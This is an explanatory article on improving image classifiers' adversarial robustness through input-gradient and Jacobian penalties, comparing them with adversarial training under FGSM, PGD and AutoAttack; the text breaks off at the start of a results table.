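# Why gradient-norm control and feature noise can improve adversarial robustness during fine-tuning, and where the gains stop

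## How small input changes raise a model's loss

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of an image by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two versions look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled them differently. Models with other architectures or training data often misclassify the same altered input too, so the weakness is not limited to one network.

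Much of a model's vulnerability to small input changes comes from how steeply its loss rises with the input. The loss is the number that training reduces. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Where the loss is steep, a small change in the right direction raises it a lot. Researchers have tried several ways of reducing this vulnerability while adapting an existing model to a new task. Some methods penalise the steepness directly, some add random noise to the numbers that the network computes internally, and some compress those numbers, or the gradients used in training, with random linear maps.

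### Budgets and accuracy

An attacker who could change an image without limit would always succeed, so every test sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. For an input x that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid input within distance ε of x that the model assigns to another class (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The most common norm for images is ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, each pixel value can change independently by up to 4 units on the scale from 0 to 255 (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*). The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, measures the combined size of all the changes instead.

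Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes that bound loose. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists both accuracies for each model. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench's ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

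### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining means training a model on a large body of general data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change, so each new task produces another complete copy of the model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory than full fine-tuning. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed, adds to it a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 4 (B has four columns and A four rows) adjusts 98,304. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Since B starts at zero, the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained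 one and has the same steepness at every input.

Adversarial fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on adversarial examples made during that training. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) used it in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* to isolate the effect of adversarial examples on a network. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier for 20 more passes through the data, using adversarial images.

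### The loss near one input

Hold the weights and the correct label fixed, and treat the loss L as a function of the input x alone, a list of d numbers. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the d input values. H is the Hessian, the d×d matrix of second derivatives. It describes curvature, or how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves.

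The attacker chooses δ to make the linear term g·δ, the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ, as large as the budget allows. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the change δᵢ to each pixel value can be anything between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The best δᵢ is therefore ε times the sign of gᵢ, which contributes ε|gᵢ| to the sum. Adding these contributions gives a largest first-order rise of ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points in the direction of g, and the rise is ε‖g‖₂.

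Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, the strongest attack of size ε in a given norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g. The dual norm is the largest value of g·δ over all changes δ of size at most 1. The dual of an ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1 and ℓ2 pairs with itself. For a per-pixel limit, the quantity to control is therefore the ℓ1 norm of g. A penalty on the ℓ2 norm bounds it only loosely, since ‖g‖₁ can be as much as √d times ‖g‖₂ for an input with d dimensions.

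A 224×224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet models, has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every entry of the gradient has size 0.0001, changing any one value has almost no effect on the loss. But ‖g‖₁ is about 15.05, so with ε = 4/255 the worst change to the whole image raises the loss by 15.05 × 0.0157, or about 0.236. With cross-entropy loss, this reduces the probability of the correct label to 79% of its original value. A gradient ten times as large would raise the loss by 2.36 and reduce that probability to less than a tenth of its original value.

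If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random and keeps its size at 4/255, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The loss then typically changes by ε‖g‖₂, about 0.0006, which is smaller than the worst-case change by a factor of √d, about 388. Real gradients have entries of unequal size, which makes this factor smaller, but it stays large whenever the gradient spreads over many pixels. This is why a model may classify images correctly despite heavy camera noise and still fail on a change nobody can see. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same cancellation when they trained a network for handwritten digits on images with random ±ε noise. The network still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise. Noise added inside the network is a different method, studied separately.

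### What curvature adds

The linear term grows in proportion to ε, and the curvature term grows in proportion to ε². If curvature adds 0.05 to the loss at 4/255 in the example above, along the same direction, the linear and curvature terms are 0.47 and 0.2 at 8/255, and 0.94 and 0.8 at 16/255. At 16/255, a defence that only lowered the gradient would therefore address about half of the increase in loss.

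Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this into bounds for a classifier with two classes. Let c be the rise in loss that would tip the input into the wrong class, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, that is, the curvature in the most curved direction. If the quadratic approximation holds, the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the model has length at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, a loss with almost no curvature (ν near 0) gives a lower bound of 1. The bound falls to 1/2 at ν = 4 and 1/3 at ν = 12, even though the gradient at x stays the same. An upper bound of the same form also falls as ν rises, and the two bounds are equal when the gradient points along the most curved direction. In the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the alignment between the gradient and that direction rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 after it. Perfect alignment would score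 1, and two random directions would score about 0.02.

Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and pass positive ones through. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its raw outputs are zero within each piece, and the outputs bend only where pieces meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure curvature by comparing the input gradients at two points a finite distance apart, which captures changes on the scale over which an attacker moves.

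Qin and colleagues bound the change in loss without the quadratic assumption. They define γ(ε, x) as the largest gap between the true loss and its linear prediction for any perturbation within the budget. The change in loss is then at most |g·δ| + γ(ε, x), so the model is robust when both terms are small. If only the first is small, the bound still allows a large change in loss, and the model may merely show gradient masking, in which adversarial examples remain but the gradients do not lead attacks to them.

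### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the ℓ∞ calculation above as an attack. It computes the input gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, giving x + ε·sign(g). If the loss were linear, no other change of at most ε per input value could raise it more. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images.

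Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller version of that step. It usually starts from a random point within the budget. Each iteration moves the input by α along the sign of the current gradient, clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and recomputes the gradient at the new point so that the attack can follow a curved loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

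The gap between a model's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD indicates how curved its loss is. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, so a linear approximation of the loss badly understated the network's vulnerability. After adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that the first-order term dominated in their own experiments, but acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate at any finite ε. Which terms dominate evidently depends on the network and how it was trained.

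PGD can also miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein attribute many of these failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack makes no progress. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction, so the apparent robustness came from the scale of the scores.

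Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, with settings that the user does not tune:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and works on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered inputs.

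The first three run for 100 iterations at a time. Croce and Hein applied the suite to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They offer the suite as a minimum test for new defences, but a defence with unusual parts may still need an attack designed for it.

### Adversarial training and its cost

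The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which in practice means a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. With seven attack steps at 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack; the same architecture trained on unmodified images had 95.2% clean accuracy. Replacing the inner maximum by its first-order value turns the objective into L + ε‖g‖₁, the ordinary loss plus a gradient-norm penalty. For small budgets, then, adversarial training and penalising the input gradient are close relatives.

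Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its derivatives. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives the usual slowdown as a factor of N for N attack steps. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives N + 1, because the weight update needs its own forward and backward pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts arithmetic operations and gets a slightly lower figure. A normal training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because its backward pass takes twice as much as its forward pass. An attack step takes only as much as two, because its backward pass skips the weight gradients. Ten attack steps therefore take 20, and the clean outputs and final update add seven, for a total of 27, or nine times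 a normal training step. LoRA reduces this computation only a little, because it avoids most of the weight gradients in the update but every attack step must still carry the derivative back through all the frozen layers to the input.

Training on FGSM examples saves compute, since it takes only about as much as two normal passes through the data. It works at small budgets, where the loss is close to linear. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues obtained 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under PGD from FGSM training that started each attack at the original image. Starting from a random point within the budget raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%. Qin and colleagues found that the loss's departure from linearity, γ, was on the order of 10 after training with one or two PGD steps, compared with 0.1 after training with four or more. Training against the weak attack had curved the loss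 surface so much that a single gradient no longer showed which input changes would raise the loss most.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best clean accuracy on that dataset was about 100%. Their fitted trends for accuracy under attack level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images in a small trial, because some changes within the 8/255 limit alter a picture enough that its original label no longer fits.

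### Three different gradients

In papers, "gradient control" may refer to controlling any of three quantities. Backpropagation computes derivatives in a neural network by starting at the loss and applying the chain rule backward through the layers. One backward pass can compute all three quantities.

The input gradient, ∂L/∂x (g in the expansion above), measures how the loss responds to a change in the input, while the weight gradient, ∂L/∂θ, measures how it responds to a change in the parameters. Adversarial training moves the input up the input gradient to build the attack and moves the weights down the weight gradient to update the model. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) saves time by computing both gradients in the same backward pass.

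The gradient at a hidden layer, ∂L/∂h, measures how the loss changes with the layer's features h, the numbers it computes. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes an algorithm called YOPO that reuses this gradient at the first layer's output to avoid running through the whole network at each attack step. The gradient at the input is ∂L/∂x = Jᵀ ∂L/∂h, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. A smaller hidden gradient therefore makes the loss less sensitive to input changes only if J does not grow to compensate. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a version of this when they applied adversarial changes to hidden layers instead of images. In networks whose features had no upper limit, training made the features so large that changes of a fixed size stopped mattering.

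A model's loss can have a large gradient with respect to the input even when its gradient with respect to the weights is small. Suppose a layer computes z = w·a, with one weight w = 100 and one input a = 0.01, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of z. The derivative of the loss with respect to the input is w, or 100, while the derivative with respect to the weight is a, or 0.01. Clipping weight gradients, a common way to stabilize training, would not affect this layer because its weight gradient is already small. A small weight gradient at the end of training is also weak evidence of robustness, because it means only that the parameters have settled, possibly where the loss is still steep in the input.

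## Gradient size and vulnerability in networks trained from scratch

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small image classifiers from random starting weights to find out how closely the size of the input gradient tracks adversarial vulnerability. They define a classifier's adversarial vulnerability as the probability that some change of size at most ε to an input drawn from the data alters the predicted class. The drop in accuracy under attack can be smaller than this probability, because a switch from one wrong class to another counts towards vulnerability but does not reduce accuracy.

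To express this definition in terms of the gradient, we replace the count of errors, which has no useful derivative, with cross-entropy, and the true worst-case rise in loss with the first-order rise. For a per-pixel budget, first-order vulnerability is then ε times the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient g over the data. Cross-entropy doesn't always track the error rate, though. In runs on 256×256-pixel images with little or no adversarial training, the test error rate kept falling throughout training, but the cross-entropy began to rise after 40 to 50 passes through the data. Vulnerability rose with it, so training for the last small gains in accuracy made the networks considerably easier to attack.

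### Why the gradient grows with image size

Before training, programmers usually draw a network's weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs of each unit, to keep the signal at a steady size from layer to layer. If a single output unit is connected directly to d pixels, each weight has a typical size of 1/√d and is the derivative of the output with respect to its pixel. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is the sum of these d absolute values, or about √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that it would grow in proportion to d, because they did not account for weights that shrink as the number of inputs grows.

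Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for deep networks. The derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is active. A weight into a unit with n inputs has variance 2/n, and a ReLU is active half the time, so each step multiplies the mean square of a path's contribution by 1/n. With one hidden layer of m units, there are m paths, each with mean square (1/d)·(1/m), so the derivative has mean square 1/d. Adding or widening layers creates more paths but reduces the mean square of each path's contribution by the same factor. Every derivative therefore stays near 1/√d in size, and ‖g‖₁ grows as √d whatever the architecture.

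The proof rests on several assumptions:

- weights have mean zero and the variance given above, are uncorrelated within a unit, and are independent between layers;
- each ReLU switches off half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- no path visits a layer twice;
- every pixel reaches the output through the same pattern of connection counts.

Fully connected networks satisfy the last condition exactly, and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, satisfy it except near the edges. The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections skip layers. Training also makes the weights depend on one another, so the theorem applies to untrained networks, and only experiments can show whether the result holds after training. Designers cannot simply start with smaller weights, because the signal in a deep network would then shrink toward zero and training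 would fail.

### Gradient norm and vulnerability after training

In the main experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, single-step adversarial examples, seven-step PGD, and a "cross-Lipschitz" penalty on the differences between the gradients of the class scores. They varied the strength of each method and attacked every resulting network with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. Networks with the same average gradient norm had nearly the same vulnerability, whichever method had been used to train them. Gradient penalties and adversarial examples also gave equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths.

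The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties mattered little. The ratio of the two norms hardly varied among these networks, so penalizing either one lowered both. Under other attacks, including FGSM and DeepFool (which searches for the nearest class boundary), the level of vulnerability differed, but it still rose nearly linearly with the gradient norm.

To test the effect of image size, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds input dimensions without adding information. Since √d is proportional to the side length, the theory predicts an eightfold increase in ‖g‖₁ from the smallest images to the largest. After training, the norm grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability increased, while clean accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at about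 the strength where clean accuracy began to fall. The attack budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Copied pixels are an artificial case, so the researchers also took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes and shrank them from 256 pixels a side. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way. PGD training gave better trade-offs on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so reducing the resolution is a poor substitute for PGD training.

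On training images, the gradient norm fell steadily after about 50 passes and stopped depending on image size, even without a penalty. On test images, it rose and still scaled with √d. The model's confidence probably explains part of this difference, since the cross-entropy gradient shrinks when the model is nearly certain of an image it has learned.

A gradient penalty acts on training images, where the gradient may already be small. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, repeat a similar earlier objection that limiting a model's response to infinitesimal changes constrains it only very near its training examples. They add that evidence supports combining such a penalty with adversarial training.

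### Double backpropagation

The idea of penalising input derivatives is much older than adversarial examples. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun proposed it for recognising written characters in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991) and *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). They wanted a network to classify new characters better, and reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output. Their method, double backpropagation, works in four steps:

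1. A forward pass computes the loss L.
2. A backward pass runs all the way to the input and gives g, while the program records each operation.
3. The program adds the penalty λ‖g‖₂² to the loss, where λ sets its strength.
4. Another backward pass differentiates this sum with respect to the weights, going back through the operations of the earlier passes.

The last step needs mixed second derivatives, which describe how the input gradient changes when the weights change. For example, a model with one weight w, output wx and loss ½(wx − y)² has the input gradient g = w(wx − y). With x = 1, y = 1 and w = 2, the loss is 0.5 and g is 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 1, and the derivative of g² is 2g(2wx − y) = 12. Adding the penalty λg² with λ = 0.1 raises the weight gradient from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2, so a gradient descent step lowers w by 2.2 times as much. According to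 *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019), any training loss that contains input derivatives needs this procedure, including the losses used to train some image generators.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested the method as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and notMNIST (letters in varied typefaces). They chose the λ that gave the best accuracy on FGSM examples made for other models, as long as the network kept at least 97% of its ordinary validation accuracy.

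The penalised networks did well against adversarial examples made for other models. Networks trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 sometimes did slightly better at perturbations up to that size, but the penalised networks generally did better at larger ones. The penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to FGSM examples computed from their own gradients. An attacker with access to the model would use those examples, so the favourable results apply mainly to attackers without access. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against both kinds of FGSM attack.

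Accuracy was a misleading measure for some of the other attacks. One of them, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, changes a few pixels at a time until the model predicts a chosen class. On penalised MNIST networks, many of the resulting images looked like the attacker's target digit, so the original label used to count them as model errors no longer fit the picture.

### A finite difference in place of the second derivative

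Double backpropagation becomes slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the exact derivative with a finite difference, a slope computed from the loss at two nearby points:

‖g‖₂² ≈ [ (L(x + h·u) − L(x)) / h ]², with u = g/‖g‖₂.

An ordinary backward pass computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, which gives the direction u. The program then treats u as a constant, computes the loss at x and at x + h·u with h = 0.01, and runs a second ordinary backward pass to get the weight gradient. For per-pixel attacks, u is instead the sign of g divided by √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so the slope along u is ‖g‖₁/√d. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. Because the two points are a finite distance apart, the penalty also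 depends on some of the curvature between them, unlike a penalty on the exact gradient.

Finlay and Oberman justify squaring the norm by imagining an attacker who pays r²/(2δ) for a change of size r, in place of a fixed budget. If the curvature is at most C, the change raises the loss by at most r‖g‖ + ½Cr², where ‖g‖ is the dual norm. Subtracting the cost and choosing the best r gives a net gain of at most

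δ‖g‖² / (2(1 − δC)).

This explains why the penalty contains ‖g‖². The argument holds only when δ is smaller than 1/C, so if the loss is strongly curved, it applies only to attackers whose objective heavily penalizes each change.

### Robustness bounds from the gradient

Finlay and Oberman also give a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful attack. Let m be the margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, and let G be the dual norm of the margin's input gradient at x. If L_max is the largest value of G over all inputs, a successful attack must change the input by at least m/L_max. This bound is weak because one input with a large gradient lowers it for every image. In their undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 gradient norm was 3.05 and the largest was 122.

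Their tighter bound uses the gradient at the image itself. No change of size ε or less can succeed if

(m − ω(ε)) / G ≥ ε,

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss −m can exceed its linear prediction, over all inputs and all changes up to size ε. It plays the same part as Qin and colleagues' γ, except that it covers every input at once. Dividing a model's scores by a large constant does not help, since the margin shrinks along with the gradient.

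Their measurements on CIFAR-10 illustrate the bound. For the network with the stronger ℓ2 penalty, the average gradient norm was 0.35, ω(0.5) was 0.02 and ω(1.0) was 0.05. For an image with margin 0.3 and an average gradient norm, (0.3 − 0.02)/0.35 = 0.8. This exceeds 0.5, so no ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can change the image's classification. At length 1.0 the result is 0.71, which is less than 1.0, so the bound gives no guarantee. For the undefended network, ω(0.5) was 1.80. A margin cannot exceed 1, so the bound cannot guarantee robustness for any image at length 0.5.

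The inequalities are proven, but nobody can compute L_max or ω(ε) exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated them by sampling and fitting a distribution of extreme values. The resulting bounds are therefore heuristic, and they failed on some test images.

### The comparison with adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman ran four attacks on 1,000 images per dataset and kept the best result for each image. The attacks were PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the gradient-free Boundary attack, and LogBarrier, which uses information about the class boundary. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 with per-pixel budgets were as follows.

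| CIFAR-10 training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

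Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive and put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. Their results support this at 2/255, where the best accuracies differ by less than two percentage points, but at 8/255 the gap is almost 13 points. Adversarial training at 2/255 also beat the stronger penalty on all three accuracies but took twice as long, so the penalty's clearest advantage was training speed. Under ℓ2 attacks, the average change needed to make a network fail had length 0.81 with a squared ℓ2 penalty, compared with 0.74 for the better adversarially trained network. However, that adversarially trained network had been trained against per-pixel attacks, and its clean accuracy was four points higher.

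On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 on four consumer graphics cards, which took about 33 hours with the penalty and 20 without it. They report top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The stronger penalty reduced it from 93.1% to 89.7% on clean images and raised it from 9.8% to 47.2% under attacks with a budget of 2/255. At 8/255, it rose only from 1.1% to 4.1%. They did not train an ImageNet model with standard multi-step adversarial training because it would have taken too long, so their comparison with that method comes from CIFAR-10.

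### Penalising the Jacobian

Some researchers penalise the Jacobian J of the class scores with respect to the input, rather than the input gradient of the loss. The toy model above shows why this can matter. With w = 10, x = 0.1 and y = 1, the model fits its example perfectly, so both the loss and its input gradient are zero. But the output has a slope of 10, so moving x to 0.2 raises the loss to 0.5. A penalty on the loss gradient would be zero at the training example, whereas a penalty on the output's derivative would still favour a smaller slope.

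An exact Jacobian penalty needs one backward pass per class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this by drawing a random unit vector v with one entry for each of the C classes. The average of C‖vᵀJ‖₂² over such vectors equals the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J, and one vector per image was enough in practice. On an MNIST network, the method took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training and reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed near 99%. The penalised network resisted PGD attacks with changes of up to 32/255 better than an adversarially trained network did. But the adversarially trained network is a weak baseline, because it had trained only on single-step attacks no larger than 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

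*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) provides a theoretical basis for such penalties. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to any class score is at most 1 in absolute value. The sum of the absolute entries of J is therefore at least as large as ‖g‖₁, and adding ε times that sum to the loss gives an upper bound on the first-order loss under a per-pixel attack. Wu and Li prove a similar bound for ℓ2 attacks using the squared entries of J. Both bounds leave out curvature. Wu and Li also multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor because the full penalty may be too strong. With a factor below 1, the proof no longer guarantees an upper bound.

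Their other result limits how much the penalised loss on new data can exceed the penalised loss on the training data. It assumes a fully connected ReLU network with bounded weights, inputs and loss, in which no unit receives an input of exactly zero. The limit falls as the average Jacobian norm on the training images falls, and it grows with √(P/n), where P is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. Their test used about 110,000 weights and 1,000 MNIST images. With these figures and the smallest ℓ1 Jacobian norm they report, 76.7, the limit exceeds 10,000. Random guessing among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3, so the theorem cannot predict the size of the effect, though it supports the direction.

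In that test, the penalty raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03 from 70.3% to 88.7%, and clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.8%. This ε is about an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same kind of images. Clean accuracy probably rose because any regularization helps when there are only 1,000 training images.

### Cause and attack strength

The gradient determines, by definition, how much an infinitesimal input change raises the loss. Whether large gradients cause vulnerability at a realistic perturbation budget is an empirical question that these experiments do not settle. Gradient penalties reduce the gradient directly, which gives better evidence than a correlation among networks, but they also change other properties. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks, the stronger ℓ2 penalty cut the average gradient norm by a factor of about 9 and ω(0.5) by a factor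 of 90. Adversarial training at 8/255 produced similar reductions in both. Either the smaller gradient or the straighter loss surface could therefore account for the added robustness.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also changed the size of the gradient by changing the architecture. Their theory predicts smaller gradients in networks that use average pooling, which shrinks feature maps by averaging neighbouring values. They trained 20 networks with average pooling and 20 with each of two alternatives. Accuracy was nearly equal, and the average-pooling networks were more robust, as the theory predicted. But their gradients after training were about ten times as large as predicted, and pooling also changes which image details reach the later layers. The result is consistent with smaller gradients improving robustness, but it doesn't separate their effect from the other effects of pooling.

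A first-order explanation works best for small attack budgets, and the budgets in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments were 6 and almost 40 times smaller than the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. Even at the smallest budget, on the enlarged images, the average gradient between an image and its attacked version was about twice the gradient at the image itself, so the loss rose about twice as much as the linear term predicted.

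None of these experiments used AutoAttack. All but Wu and Li's predate its release in 2020, and Wu and Li used only PGD. Finlay and Oberman also used a gradient-free attack, which makes it less likely that their penalty merely hid adversarial examples from PGD. A stronger attack could still lower the accuracies they measured at 8/255, where networks trained with the penalty were already much less robust than adversarially trained ones.

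## Gradient-norm penalties on pretrained ImageNet models

A gradient penalty can be added after normal training. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*) trained small image classifiers normally, then continued training them with a penalty on J, the Jacobian of the class scores. The penalty is proportional to the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of J's squared entries.

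They reason from the distance to the nearest class boundary. Suppose the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by at least m. If the scores were linear in the input, any change that made another class win would have an ℓ2 length of at least m/(√2‖J‖_F). With m = 5 and ‖J‖_F = 2, that is 1.77. Cross-entropy training increases m, and the penalty reduces ‖J‖_F.

Jakubovitz and Giryes used DeepFool to measure robustness as the average size of the change that fooled the network, relative to the size of the image. On MNIST, adding the Jacobian penalty in a second training phase raised this figure from 0.207 to 0.342 and lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 98.4%. Using the penalty from the beginning gave 0.329 and almost the same clean accuracy, so the timing mattered little. On CIFAR-10, the figure rose from 0.012 to 0.034 with no loss of clean accuracy. Penalising the Jacobian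 of an earlier layer worked less well (on MNIST, 0.282 for the last hidden layer and 0.232 for the one before it), probably because the later layers could still amplify changes.

The only attacks in these tests were DeepFool, FGSM and the saliency-map attack, which are weak by later standards. The adversarially trained baseline, which used DeepFool examples, was also weak. When those examples made up half of each batch, the MNIST network became easier to fool than an undefended one. Stronger attacks can overturn such results. An edition of RobustBench from about the end of 2020 lists another defence that uses the Jacobian, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks*, with 93.79% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.26% under AutoAttack.

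### A Swin Transformer trained on natural images

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested a gradient penalty on ImageNet with AutoAttack. Their main model was Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer, an image classifier with about 88 million parameters. They minimised

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁,

where L is the cross-entropy loss, g is its input gradient at an unattacked image, ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. The network receives pixel values divided by σ, so a change of 4/255 to a pixel becomes a change of about 0.070 at the network's input. If both weights were 1, the objective would be the first-order form of adversarial training, L + ε‖g‖₁. The chosen weights make the penalty one and a half times as strong relative to the ordinary loss. Unlike Finlay and Oberman, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not square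 the norm, and they differentiate it exactly, by double backpropagation.

Training started from a public Swin-B checkpoint in timm, a library of pretrained image models, and continued on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data). This took about a week on eight V100 graphics cards, which is shorter than the roughly three weeks needed for a full 300-epoch training run but much longer than typical fine-tuning on a small dataset. Training used the usual random crops, blends and erasures, but no adversarial attacks. The penalty's weight rose gradually over the first five epochs.

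For comparison, the researchers adversarially trained the same checkpoint with three PGD steps at 4/255. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack at three budgets, and training time per batch.

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
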